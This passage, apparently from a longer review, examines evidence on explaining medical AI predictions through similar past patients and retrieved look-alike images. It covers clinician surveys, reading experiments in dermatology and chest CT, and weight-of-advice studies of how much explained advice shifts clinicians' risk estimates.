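**Suggesting an action.** Tonekaboni and colleagues give little weight to explanations that inform clinicians about a model but don't affect what they do next. The ward table does badly by this standard because it shows the doctor that three similar patients got worse, which the warning already implied, but not what might have helped them. Adding each patient's treatment would help the Toronto clinicians who were curious about what had been done and how it turned out. But because of confounding by indication, the treatments given to the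 sickest patients would tend to appear beside the worst outcomes.

Some clinicians may prefer past cases to direct advice. A Bristol doctor who was uncomfortable with software recommending an action wanted to see the data, or "things that happen", and then make the decision. Similar-patient retrieval would allow this. The same doctor worried that being offered three options would make it harder to think of a fourth. Showing three similar patients who all received the same drug could also make it harder to think of alternatives.

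**Overload.** For this step, Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a general text on human factors and measure nothing themselves. The pressure itself is well described. In *Humanizing care in the ICU*, 14 staff at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, interviewed in 2024 and 2025, attributed hurried care to time constraints, workload and information demands. The Bristol clinicians said anything requiring several clicks would distract them. They proposed showing a short summary first, with more detail for anyone who wants it.

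Designers can shorten the reading in several ways, and each one gives something up.

| Display beside the warning | What the doctor reads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete records | Three hospital stays | Nothing, if she has time to read them |
| A table of all 55 features | 165 values | How each stay unfolded |
| A summary of each patient | A few sentences | Whatever the summary treats as unimportant |
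| Only the main differences from the current patient | Perhaps five to ten values | Proof that the other features match |
| "38 of the 100 most similar patients got worse" | One line | The individual patients |

*Comparables XAI* (2026) presents differences in a more elaborate way, tracing how the model's estimate changes as an example's features are changed into those of the current case. Suppose the model gives patient B a risk of 48%. Reducing her oxygen from five litres to four, to match the man's, might lower that to 41%, and changing her other values to his might raise it to 44%, the model's estimate for him. The doctor would learn that the difference in oxygen affects the model's estimate most, but not whether B would have done better on four litres, because the trace describes only the model. *Comparables XAI* leaves to future work how much mental effort this analysis takes compared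 with simply looking at examples.

Software can also compare the patient with a whole group. One display in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* lists the current patient's most typical and most unusual features compared with similar cases. A doctor can use this list without reading about any past patient. A count of outcomes, such as "38 of 100", is even quicker to read, but it is close to being another risk score because it leaves out the individual patients whose stories were supposed to make the prediction easier to understand.

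The objection about time therefore applies strongly to complete records shown beside an urgent alarm but only weakly to a one-line count shown to a doctor planning the next day's treatment, although such a count is barely a similar-patient explanation.

### Last for use, ahead on trust

Hou and Wang's 2025 survey is more direct evidence, because its participants saw patients that software had retrieved. Hou and Wang asked 32 practitioners, mostly nurses, about four explanations for a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's admission note. Two highlighted words in the note, one was a short rationale written by a language model, and one showed three similar past patients, chosen with the same-outcome filter.

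The practitioners ranked similar-patient explanations last for real use and strongly favoured the written rationales. However, similar-patient explanations did better on trust than highlighted words.

These results are compatible. A highlighted word shows roughly what the model responded to, while a past patient who died seems like evidence that the prediction is right. A nurse could find that evidence persuasive and still not want to read three other patients' notes for every prediction. But the extra trust may have been undeserved, because the filter ensured that all three patients' outcomes matched the prediction.

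In their conclusion, Hou and Wang stress that participants thought evidence-based explanations such as similar patients were important for building trust. But the same participants ranked the similar-patient display last for use, and a hospital that read only the conclusion might buy one without knowing this.

The ranking may also reflect this design. Admission notes are long, so similar patients probably took more reading than the other three explanations, and a compact table might have done better. The mix of professions may matter too. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses may have less use for explanations that support diagnosis and treatment planning, because they follow standard protocols more often than physicians do. A survey of mostly nurses is therefore weak evidence about physicians working through difficult diagnoses, where the Toronto clinicians thought similar patients would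 be most valuable.

### When there is time to look

The European Union defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, too many for any doctor to know, and patients often wait a long time for a diagnosis. A physician who has been puzzled by a case for months can spare half an hour to compare it with a similar one that looks promising.

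Schaaf, Sedlmayr and colleagues (2021), in *Visualization of Similar Patients in a Clinical Decision Support System*, asked how to present similar patients. They ran a two-hour focus group, led from University Hospital Frankfurt, in March 2019. The 17 participants were six physicians who worked with rare diseases and eleven non-physicians with research experience in medical informatics. They discussed pictures of possible screens, then rated ten elements from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), seven of which are in the table.

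| Element of the screen | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Table comparing chosen patients side by side | 4.35 |
| Choice of which criteria count towards similarity | 4.17 |
| Chart of a measurement over time | 4.17 |
| Timeline of a patient's history | 4.11 |
| Symbol showing how much each criterion affected the similarity | 3.18 |
| Plot of similarity scores from 0 to 1 | 3.06 |
| Boxes sized by how similar each patient is | 2.75 |

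Participants preferred displays that either show how two patients are alike or let the physician decide what should count towards similarity. Displays that reduce similarity to a single number or size did worse, and one participant complained that the boxes made it hard to see where the similarity lay. Another asked who sets the weights and whether two symptoms that occur together should count for more. Participants did not want every detail about the similarity measure, though, since they disliked the symbol that would have shown each criterion's influence.

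These ratings concern how to show similar patients. The researchers didn't ask whether physicians would prefer something else, such as a list of candidate diagnoses. Most of the raters were not physicians, and the averages combine their ratings with those of physicians. The best-rated elements would also take the most time on a busy ward, because users have to choose criteria and study timelines.

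Schaaf and colleagues went on to build the system, which compares an undiagnosed patient with records from eight German university hospitals. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for rare diseases* (Schaaf, Sedlmayr and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the system in which users thought aloud as they worked.

Effort can put people off even when they aren't rushed. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of artificial intelligence. Each participant considered imaginary tasks, including checking their own diabetes risk and identifying birds for an exam. They looked at cards showing twelve kinds of explanatory information, then chose, ranked and combined the ones they found useful.

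Participants found similar examples immediately understandable. One of them, aged 33, had thought diabetes unlikely until reading about a similar person who developed it. The participant said the example "kind of got me in the gut" and made the prediction seem more believable. This is a reason for caution, because one person's illness can be more moving than an accuracy figure even though it is almost no evidence that a model is accurate.

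Another participant in the same diabetes task thought similar examples were unimportant because using them meant reading other people's records. Some participants were confused when similar cases had different predictions. Several wanted to compare cases side by side, and one asked for a table with the important features highlighted, like the display that the German group rated best.

Jin and colleagues suggest that typical examples could reduce the confusion because they differ more clearly from one prediction to another. Typical examples may help people learn to recognise birds, but in a prognosis they would hide the mixture of outcomes, as the same-outcome filter does. Clinicians are more used to uncertain prognoses than the participants were, so they may react differently to mixed outcomes.

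### Critical care opinion in 2026

Two studies published in 2026 asked hospital staff about explanations for warnings much like the one on the ward. Neither offered them similar patients.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a hospital's early warning score will trigger an alarm. The prototype listed three contributing factors under each warning. For one patient, two explanation methods gave different factors, and only one method picked out the vital sign that had triggered the alarm.

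The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the warning was right. Six of the 14 said or implied that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because the staff would examine the patient anyway. If clinicians feel the same way about similar-patient explanations, they may not mind much when two similarity measures return different patients. That would be reassuring if they examine their own patient regardless, but worrying if they draw conclusions from the similar patients they are shown.

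Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, optional and concise, and ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. Seven also thought an explanation could relieve overload by sorting through information and prompting safety checks, whereas similar patients were described as a cause of overload in the Toronto interviews. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new or the clinician is inexperienced, and less once people have learned to rely on the tool's predictions. A panel of similar patients that a junior doctor could open for a puzzling case would fit these preferences better than a list under every warning, though nobody asked the participants about either design.

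Seven participants valued explanations that fit the way they already thought about a patient. Doctors with this preference would favour similar patients who confirm their opinion. Rahman and colleagues used only correct warnings in their scenarios, so the interviews can't show whether an explanation that fits a doctor's thinking would make a wrong warning harder to catch.

Brown and colleagues, whose model predicts death or a move to intensive care, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation for each of five synthetic high-risk patients based on real records. These were a feature-contribution explanation, a counterfactual explanation showing which measurements would have to be different for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the patient above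 it.

| Average response | Feature contributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It helped me understand the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's own ranking of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature contributions did best on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them, but the advantage was modest. The best and worst explanations differed by about a quarter of a point on the trust scale, where a full point separates a neutral answer from agreeing somewhat. When participants gave an overall verdict after all five cases, the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant.

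The study's software built counterfactuals by replacing some of the patient's measurements with values from past patients' records. The clinicians saw the changed measurements but not the patients they came from, and the software had not chosen those patients for their overall similarity. The ratings therefore can't show how clinicians would have rated a display of similar patients.

Brown and colleagues' results also can't be combined with Hou and Wang's into one ranking. Feature contributions scored higher on trust than two alternatives when the model used measurements, but highlighted words, a rough equivalent for text, scored lower on trust than similar patients when the model used notes. Differences in the data, the display and the mix of participants could each explain this.

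Brown and colleagues found that about 77% of participants wanted only the few most important features, and 84% of those who answered preferred a short rule to a complete one. Nearly half wanted to see several kinds of explanation together. Clinicians might therefore accept a brief comparison with past patients beside a short list of features, even if they would reject three full patient records.

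### What a stated preference can show

Asking clinicians is the quickest way to find faults that a computational test would miss. For example, an AUROC doesn't measure whether an explanation repeats what clinicians already know, or whether they will click through three pages to reach it. Clinicians' preferences may also help predict adoption, since a panel they say they would never open is unlikely to help anyone.

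Opinions can change with use, however. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 experiment on estimating fetal age from ultrasound images, clinicians rated how comfortable they would be using machine learning for the task in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the experiment to 3.50 afterwards. The clinicians in Toronto had only imagined the similar-patient display they were judging, and using one might have made them like it more or less.

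People are also poor judges of how an explanation affects them. Brown and colleagues warn that self-reported measures don't always match objective ones, so a clinician who reports understanding a model may still be unable to predict what it will do. Reports that explanations take extra time should also be checked against measured times. Clinicians in the ultrasound experiment did not take significantly longer when they had explanations. Researchers have to collect both preferences and decisions to compare them, as Du and colleagues did with obstetricians.

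Higher reported trust is hard to interpret, even when clinicians report it accurately, because more trust can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, clinicians catch ten of its 20 errors and wrongly overrule five of its correct predictions, so they make 85 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades them to follow the model every time, they make 80 correct decisions, but they would probably still give the explanation an excellent rating for trust.

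## Reading experiments with similar medical images

Clinicians may like seeing similar patients without diagnosing any better. Medical images are good for testing whether similar cases improve diagnosis, because an image usually has one correct diagnosis, which researchers can often confirm from a tissue sample. In these reading experiments, doctors diagnose a set of images alone and then diagnose images with the help of content-based image retrieval, which searches for images that look alike. The researchers compare the scores.

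### Look-alikes from memory

Doctors already compare patients with cases they remember. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, asked residents and general practitioners to diagnose skin disorders. The doctors did better when they had earlier seen a similar case in the same setting. They gained more from a case that looked similar than from one of the same disease that looked different, so the benefit didn't come only from being reminded of the disease. It lasted at least two weeks and was about the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several diagnoses before choosing. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that about 30% of diagnosis in studies of skin disease depends on similarity to one particular earlier case.

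A look-alike can also have a different disease. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede et al., 2010) describes an experiment in Rotterdam in which 36 internal medicine residents assessed six written cases and then quickly diagnosed eight more. Four of the eight resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the rest, and they gave the earlier case's diagnosis twice as often when they had seen that case. First-year residents scored higher on the look-alikes, with 2.03 compared with 1.42 on the rest. Both groups improved on the look-alikes when they went back over the findings systematically.

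Later experiments have not settled how strong the effect is. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used the same method with 117 residents and found no significant bias. But Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, found that residents in Brazil were twice as likely to give a look-alike's diagnosis if they had not recently studied the diseases it could be confused with. Reading about a disease can also have this effect. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one disease and six hours later scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled it, compared with 0.70 on comparable cases.

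An image search can help or mislead a doctor, since the closest match may or may not have the patient's disease. Its advantage over memory is that the doctor can see when several similar cases have different diagnoses, which might prompt the second thoughts that helped the residents in Rotterdam. Experience may matter too. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that medical students with no clinical training did better when they matched new cases to earlier ones, especially if the new case was atypical, whereas residents did better by analysing features.

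### One network, three displays

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues tested whether it matters how software presents its findings. They trained a neural network to sort close-up photographs of pigmented skin spots into seven diagnoses, from harmless moles to melanoma, and turned its output into three displays. The 302 readers came from 41 countries, and more than half were qualified dermatologists. Each reader diagnosed images in batches of 28, first without help and then with one kind of help for each image.

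| Help | What the reader saw | Accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The image alone | | 5.6 seconds |
| Class probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Malignancy probability | One percentage | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | The four closest images for each diagnosis | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |

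The readers took about three times as long with similar images as they did unaided, without benefiting. They enlarged few of the small pictures, and fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues argue that the display was too demanding because readers had to work out a diagnosis by comparing images, whereas the percentages gave them one. They add that another form of image search might help.

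The image display was an unusually strict test. It always showed 28 pictures, four per diagnosis. Because every label appeared equally often, readers could use the display only by judging which group looked most like the patient's spot, and they had to do this on a website built mainly for phones.

Readers can use the network's percentages without comparing images. The network was right for 77.7% of images on average across the seven diagnoses, so a reader who always chose the diagnosis with the highest percentage would have scored about the same as the readers did with the network's help.

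Tschandl and colleagues then gave 155 readers deliberately corrupted percentages, with the highest assigned to a random wrong diagnosis. Correct percentages had raised the readers' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points. The corrupted ones lowered it by 6.3 points, and experts lost accuracy as well as beginners. Nobody ran the same test with similar images, where a reader might notice that the matches looked nothing like the patient's spot.

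### Six labelled neighbours

At the University Hospital Zurich, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, got a very different result with the same kind of images. A specialist with more than 25 years' experience and eight residents each diagnosed 100 images. A day later they saw the same images upside down, each with its six closest matches, whose coloured borders showed their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and confidence from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 5. The readers missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21, and wrongly diagnosed melanoma 81 times, down from 171.

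Gassner and colleagues had also changed the search itself. They trained a network to classify skin images, then made a saliency map for each image, which marks the parts that most affect the network's answer. They trained the network again on the images and maps together, and used the retrained network to find matches. Averaged over the seven diagnoses, the closest match had the right diagnosis 84% of the time, compared with 77% without the maps. For all six matches, the figures were 81% and 65%.

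The improvement varied by disease. For dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, the share of closest matches that were right rose from 55% to 100%, but for the group that includes squamous cell carcinoma it fell from 69% to 59%. The readers saw only the results of the improved search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maps made any difference to their diagnoses.

A reader could have obtained most of the gain in accuracy without looking at the matches at all. The most common label among the six was the correct diagnosis for 89.2% of the images, which is better than the readers did with the labels in front of them. Only two of the nine beat it, and they were the two who had been most accurate unaided. Suppose a reader adopts the majority label on 84% of images, picked at random, and keeps her first answer on the others:

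$$0.84 \times 89.2\% + 0.16 \times 62.2\% \approx 84.9\%$$

This is the score the nine readers averaged. It doesn't prove that they copied, but they could have reached the same accuracy that way.

The readers changed 224 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones. Twelve of those 20 new errors matched the majority label, which was wrong for about 97 of the 900 readings. Gassner and colleagues don't report how many of those 97 readings began with the right answer, so we can't tell how often a wrong label misled the readers. Switching in 12 out of 80 such readings would mean they resisted the wrong label well, while switching in 12 out of 15 would mean they usually followed it.

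The mix of images also helps explain the gain. Almost 80% of the test images were ordinary moles, so someone who answered "mole" every time would have scored far above the unaided readers. A reader who sees six moles on the screen learns that moles are common in this collection, as well as what they look like. Knowing that they are common would by itself reduce false alarms about melanoma. Tschandl and colleagues used equal numbers of each diagnosis, so their readers could not gain in this way.

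### Chest scans

A chest CT scan is more complex than a skin image, with hundreds of cross-sections. Interstitial lung diseases, which inflame or scar the tissue around the air sacs, are especially hard to tell apart because many produce the same patterns.

Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, built a collection of 288 patients, each with one of four interstitial lung diseases. Their software measured the extent and location of each abnormal pattern in a scan and returned the three most similar scans with their diagnoses. Eight readers interpreted 80 test scans alone and again two weeks later with the matches, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. The eight included physicians who were not radiologists, according to a trade report, AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic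 accuracy*.

Agreement among the readers also rose from 0.32 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is an improvement if the matches led them to see the same features, but agreement would also rise if they all copied the same three labels.

In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested a search service at University Hospital Essen in Germany, which had developed it with the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. The radiologist outlines a suspicious area on the scan. The software compares it with 13,658 marked areas from 621 patients, who had 69 lung diseases between them, and lists the eight most similar diseases with example images. Five residents named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 50 scans. Without the service, they included the right one for 9.2 scans on average, and the average was 16.8 when they used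 it at least three months later.

The residents improved a lot but were still wrong about two scans in three. Besides the images, they had only each patient's age and sex, which makes the task harder than hospital practice. A list of eight different diseases has no majority label, but a resident could still copy the top three names into the three spaces provided. The service also opens textbook pages about each disease, so the residents may have learned as much from reading as from comparing pictures. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

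Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a novel content-based image retrieval system for the differentiation*, reported the largest gains. Three novices and three residents read 50 scans, first alone and two months later with an image search covering 79 lung diseases. The novices' scores rose from 18%, 28% and 44% to 84%, 82% and 90%, and the residents' from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%. Readers could also consult a built-in textbook and narrow the results by clinical facts, such as whether the patient smoked. Because readers with such different training all reached between 82% and 96%, the software probably supplied most of the answer.

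Seeing similar cases may help radiologists most with borderline scans. In *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists classified 321 scans by how strongly they suggested usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring, first without similar cases and then with them. According to a summary from Coreline Soft, which sells related software, accuracy and agreement between readers improved, most clearly for scans of intermediate likelihood.

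### Telling comparison from copying

Copying the majority label can help patients. If the label is right 89% of the time and the doctor 62%, a patient with a suspicious spot is better off when the doctor copies it. But a hospital that only wants this benefit could show the label by itself, which takes seconds to read. The reason to show the images is that the doctor can check whether they resemble the patient's, and so catch the software's mistakes.

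Researchers can test whether the images add anything to their labels by dividing readers into groups. One group would see only the labels of the six nearest images, such as "five moles, one melanoma", and another would see the same labels with the images. A third group, shown the images without labels, would show how much readers get from resemblance and their own knowledge. Tschandl and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their readers did better with percentages alone than with a balanced set of images, but no group saw the nearest images in their natural proportions.

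The most informative images would be those whose neighbours mostly have the wrong diagnosis. Suppose readers start with the right answer on 100 such images. If 40 keep it after seeing only the labels and 60 keep it after seeing the labels and pictures, then the pictures have prevented 20 errors. The effect on overall accuracy might be barely visible, because such images are rare when the search works well; in Zurich they made up about a tenth of the readings. Researchers would have to include extra ones on purpose, as Tschandl and colleagues did with their corrupted percentages.

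An easier check is to publish the accuracy of the majority label next to the readers' accuracy, as Gassner and colleagues did. If the readers are no more accurate than the label, their accuracy is not evidence that they used the images well. For the Essen service, the equivalent figure is how often the first three diseases on its list included the right one.

### The second look

In the Zurich experiment, as in most of the chest experiments, every reader assessed the same cases first alone and later with help. The second score therefore reflects the help, plus any gain from practice and from having seen the cases before. Turning an image upside down or waiting three months makes a particular case harder to remember, but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

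Haubold and colleagues ran two more rounds to try to rule out practice as the cause of the original gain. A year after using the service, three of the residents read the 50 scans without it. They did not do significantly better than they had with it, although they had now seen every scan three times, which makes practice an unlikely explanation. They then read the scans again with the service on the same day, and their scores rose significantly. The same-day comparison is weaker, because a resident who looks at a difficult scan twice in one day might improve without help.

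In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, the malignancy percentage and the similar images serve as controls for the effect of a second look. Readers using these displays also answered alone first and with help straight afterwards, but their accuracy did not improve, so a second look at a skin image evidently adds little accuracy by itself.

A stronger design never shows a reader the same case twice. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, a 2024 study from Berlin, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues had 36 radiologists read MRI scans of growths in and around the eye. Each read four scans with an image search and four different ones without it, and half of the radiologists used the search first. They could use Google and radiology reference sites with or without the search. Accuracy was 63.2% without the search and 73.6% with it, a barely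 statistically significant difference (p = 0.049).

In Vienna, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) also gave eight radiologists different chest scans to read with and without an image search, and let them use their normal references (*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation*). The radiologists were right in 44.9% of readings without the search and 46.7% with it. They all worked without the search first, and most used it about a year later, so practice could have contributed to even this small difference.

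The smallest of these experiments took place at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025), two residents read 14 chest scans without the Siemens search and again six weeks later with it. Together they were right in 10 of 28 readings the first time and 13 of 28 the second. One resident improved from five correct scans to eight, while the other stayed at five.

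| Experiment | Readers | Same cases read twice | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues, chest | 6 | Yes | 45% | 89% |
| Gassner and colleagues, skin | 9 | Yes | 62% | 85% |
| Haubold and colleagues, chest | 5 | Yes | 18% | 34% |
| Choe and colleagues, chest | 8 | Yes | 46% | 61% |
| Böttcher and colleagues, chest | 2 | Yes | 36% | 46% |
| Rumberger and colleagues, eye | 36 | No | 63% | 74% |
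| Röhrich and colleagues, chest | 8 | No | 45% | 47% |

The gains are smaller where readers never saw a case twice, but the experiments also differ in what readers could consult without the search. In the Atlanta, Berlin and Vienna experiments, readers could still look things up, as they would in a hospital, so these experiments come closer to measuring what a hospital would gain by buying the software. The Essen residents had no reference material on their first attempt, and Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the service is better than a good textbook.

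The abstracts of the Berlin and Vienna papers also give more flattering figures. Röhrich and colleagues report 34.7% and 42.2% as overall accuracy, but according to their table these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Rumberger and colleagues highlight a rise from 55.9% to 70.6%, which compares readings that used only the normal references with readings that used only the search.

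Both comparisons are misleading because the radiologists chose when to look something up. Without the search, the Berlin radiologists answered 43 of 144 cases without looking anything up and got about 80% of them right. With the search one click away, they consulted something in 92% of cases, including many they would otherwise have answered from their own knowledge. The easier cases therefore moved into the group where the search was used and raised its score.

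### How long it takes

Clinicians in Toronto had objected that similar patients take too long to read about, and several of these experiments measured the time.

| Experiment | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, skin | 5.6 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Böttcher and colleagues, chest | 166 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Haubold and colleagues, chest | 205 seconds | 251 seconds |
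| Rumberger and colleagues, eye | 260 seconds | 257 seconds |
| Röhrich and colleagues, chest | 279 seconds | 222 seconds |

Whether a search adds time depends mostly on what it replaces. A dermatologist who names a skin spot in six seconds doesn't need extra reading, so eleven more seconds seems a lot. A radiologist with a puzzling scan might spend minutes on reference sites, and a search that goes straight to likely diseases can replace that reading. In Berlin, radiologists used the reference site Radiopaedia for 60% of cases without the search and 18% with it.

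Practice with the software also affects reading time. After a 15-minute introduction, the Essen residents took 77 seconds longer per scan with the service than without it over the first 25 scans, but only 13 seconds longer over the last 25.

Reading time fell most in the Vienna experiment, by 31% after adjusting for differences between readers, but the search can't account for all of the reduction. The average time also fell, from 186 to 115 seconds, in readings where the radiologists looked nothing up. They may have become faster in the year between the two phases, or the readings in which they looked nothing up in the second phase may have been the easiest.

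Total reading time can also stay nearly the same while readers change what they look at. In Atlanta, the residents spent 104 seconds per scan on the patient's own images when they worked alone and 54 seconds when they had to use the search. Their time on the search and other references rose from 31 to 81 seconds. They may have needed less time with the patient's images because they had seen the scans before. But if the search drew their attention away from the patient, a hospital would want to know.

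When the Atlanta residents could choose whether to use the search, they used it for 18 of 28 readings in one session and 15 of 28 in a later one. They considered it relevant to their decision in about half of the readings in which they used it.

### Why images may suit the method

A doctor can often see in a moment that two skin spots look alike, but to compare two hospital stays she has to read both. She can also judge an image match for herself, because the photographs show most of what the software compared, even if she can't tell which parts it relied on. On the ward screen, she sees only four of patient B's features and has to trust the software about the other 51.

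A mediocre search is also more useful when readers can quickly dismiss the bad matches and use a good one. In the earlier test on obstructive lung disease, Choe and colleagues found that one radiologist rated at least one of the five retrieved scans as very similar for 49 of the 50 queries, and the other did so for all 50. But the two radiologists agreed only moderately on which scans were alike, so different readers might pick different ones.

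The question is also simpler, because a patient's later treatment does not change the diagnosis of the retrieved mole, but that diagnosis must be confirmed. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, warns that without reliable confirmation even the most similar-looking case can mislead. Tissue samples confirmed half of the diagnoses in the Zurich collection, and follow-up, expert agreement or a specialised microscope confirmed the rest.

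CT scans have only part of this advantage. The radiologist has to choose which area to search from, and a poor choice returns poor matches. The software then shows small areas of other people's lungs, but the diagnosis may depend on how disease spreads through both lungs, how it has changed since the last scan, and whether the patient keeps pigeons or takes a drug that damages the lungs. Radiologists can't compare those facts at a glance because they are in the patient's record.

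## Experiments on advice from patient records

A doctor who judges a patient's risk from the record gives a percentage, and nobody can mark a single estimate of 30% as right or wrong, as they could a radiologist's diagnosis. Researchers who study predictions from patient records therefore often measure how far advice moves the clinician's estimate, which they call the weight of advice.

### Measuring how far advice moves a clinician

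The clinician estimates the risk, sees the system's advice, and then estimates the risk again.

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose the doctor puts the risk of the man with pneumonia at 20%, the system estimates 60%, and she changes her estimate to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between her estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

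Giving advice a high weight is good only if the advice is right. Over-reliance means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers test for it by including cases that the model got wrong. If an explanation helps clinicians judge the advice, they should give more weight to correct predictions than to wrong ones.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. The same shift also gets a smaller weight when the first estimate is further from the advice. If the advice is 60%, moving from 50% to 55% gives a weight of 0.5, while moving from 20% to 25% gives 0.125.

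### One similar patient against feature contributions

Du and colleagues (2022) used the weight of advice to compare a similar-patient explanation with a feature-contribution explanation. Their model predicts which overweight pregnant women will develop gestational diabetes. It uses five facts from the first antenatal visit: age, weight, white cell count, weeks of pregnancy and family history of diabetes.

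The 25 participants, all working in Ireland, were 19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives. In an online survey, each assessed four real patients from a Dublin hospital, two of whom the model had classified wrongly. They first estimated each woman's risk from the five facts. Then they saw the model's prediction, "high risk" or "low risk", with an explanation, and estimated again. For one correct and one wrong prediction, the explanation was a bar chart of feature contributions. For the other two, it was the most similar woman in the training data, shown beside the current patient. Du and colleagues applied the same-outcome filter, so this woman's outcome always matched the model's prediction.

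Participants moved towards the advice with both explanations, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.775). They left their estimate unchanged 22% of the time with feature contributions and 18% with the similar patient. Neither explanation led them to give significantly more weight to correct predictions than to wrong ones. With the similar patient, they gave slightly more weight to the wrong ones, though this could easily be due to chance.

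Preferences were much clearer. Twelve participants wanted both the similar patient and the feature contributions, ten wanted only feature contributions, two wanted neither, and one, a midwife, wanted only the similar patient. But the ten who preferred feature contributions did not give significantly more weight to advice shown with feature contributions.

Du and colleagues found that their explained advice had a substantial effect on decisions. But every prediction in the experiment came with an explanation, so participants might have changed their decisions just as much after reading only "high risk". An earlier clinical experiment that Du and colleagues cite compared advice with and without explanations, and found that healthcare providers took more advice when it was explained.

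The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Du and colleagues counted "high risk" as 100% and "low risk" as 0%, although the model labels a patient "high risk" at anything above 50%. A doctor who raises her estimate from 40% to 60% has fully accepted the label, but her weight is 0.33. A doctor who starts at 80%, reads "high risk" and stays at 80% already agrees with the model, but scores 0 as if he had ignored it. Some of the unchanged estimates may therefore reflect agreement with the model.

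With so few answers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the explanations. Each participant assessed only one correct and one wrong prediction with each explanation. Participants also disagreed widely before seeing any advice, with estimates for one of the women ranging from 8% to 92%.

Attitudes seemed to matter more than the type of explanation. Obstetricians who were keener on using decision support gave the advice more weight (p = 0.049). That result is borderline, but it is consistent with a 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, in which clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies.

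### How many patients make an argument

One obstetrician in Du and colleagues' survey objected that a single similar patient does not predict the current patient's risk, and wrote that the comparison should be with "a large group of similar patients, not just one case".

The obstetrician is statistically right. The table shows which risks would be compatible with the outcomes of 1, 10 or 100 similar patients, if they were a random sample of people with the current patient's risk.

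| Similar patients | Developed diabetes | Plausible range for the true risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |

One patient's case can rule out only very low risks. The case in Du and colleagues' survey did not rule out even those, because the patient was selected with a same-outcome filter.

A larger group reduces the effect of chance but includes people who are less like the patient. The hundredth-closest woman may differ from the patient in ways that matter, and the narrower range does not reflect those differences.

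A single case could still give the clinician a reason to doubt the comparison, and perhaps the prediction, if she sees that this closest match differs from her patient in something important. The display therefore has to include facts that the model lacks. Du and colleagues showed only the five features that the model used. A dietitian in the survey complained that height was missing, and the similar patient's height was missing too.

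### Persuasion without better decisions

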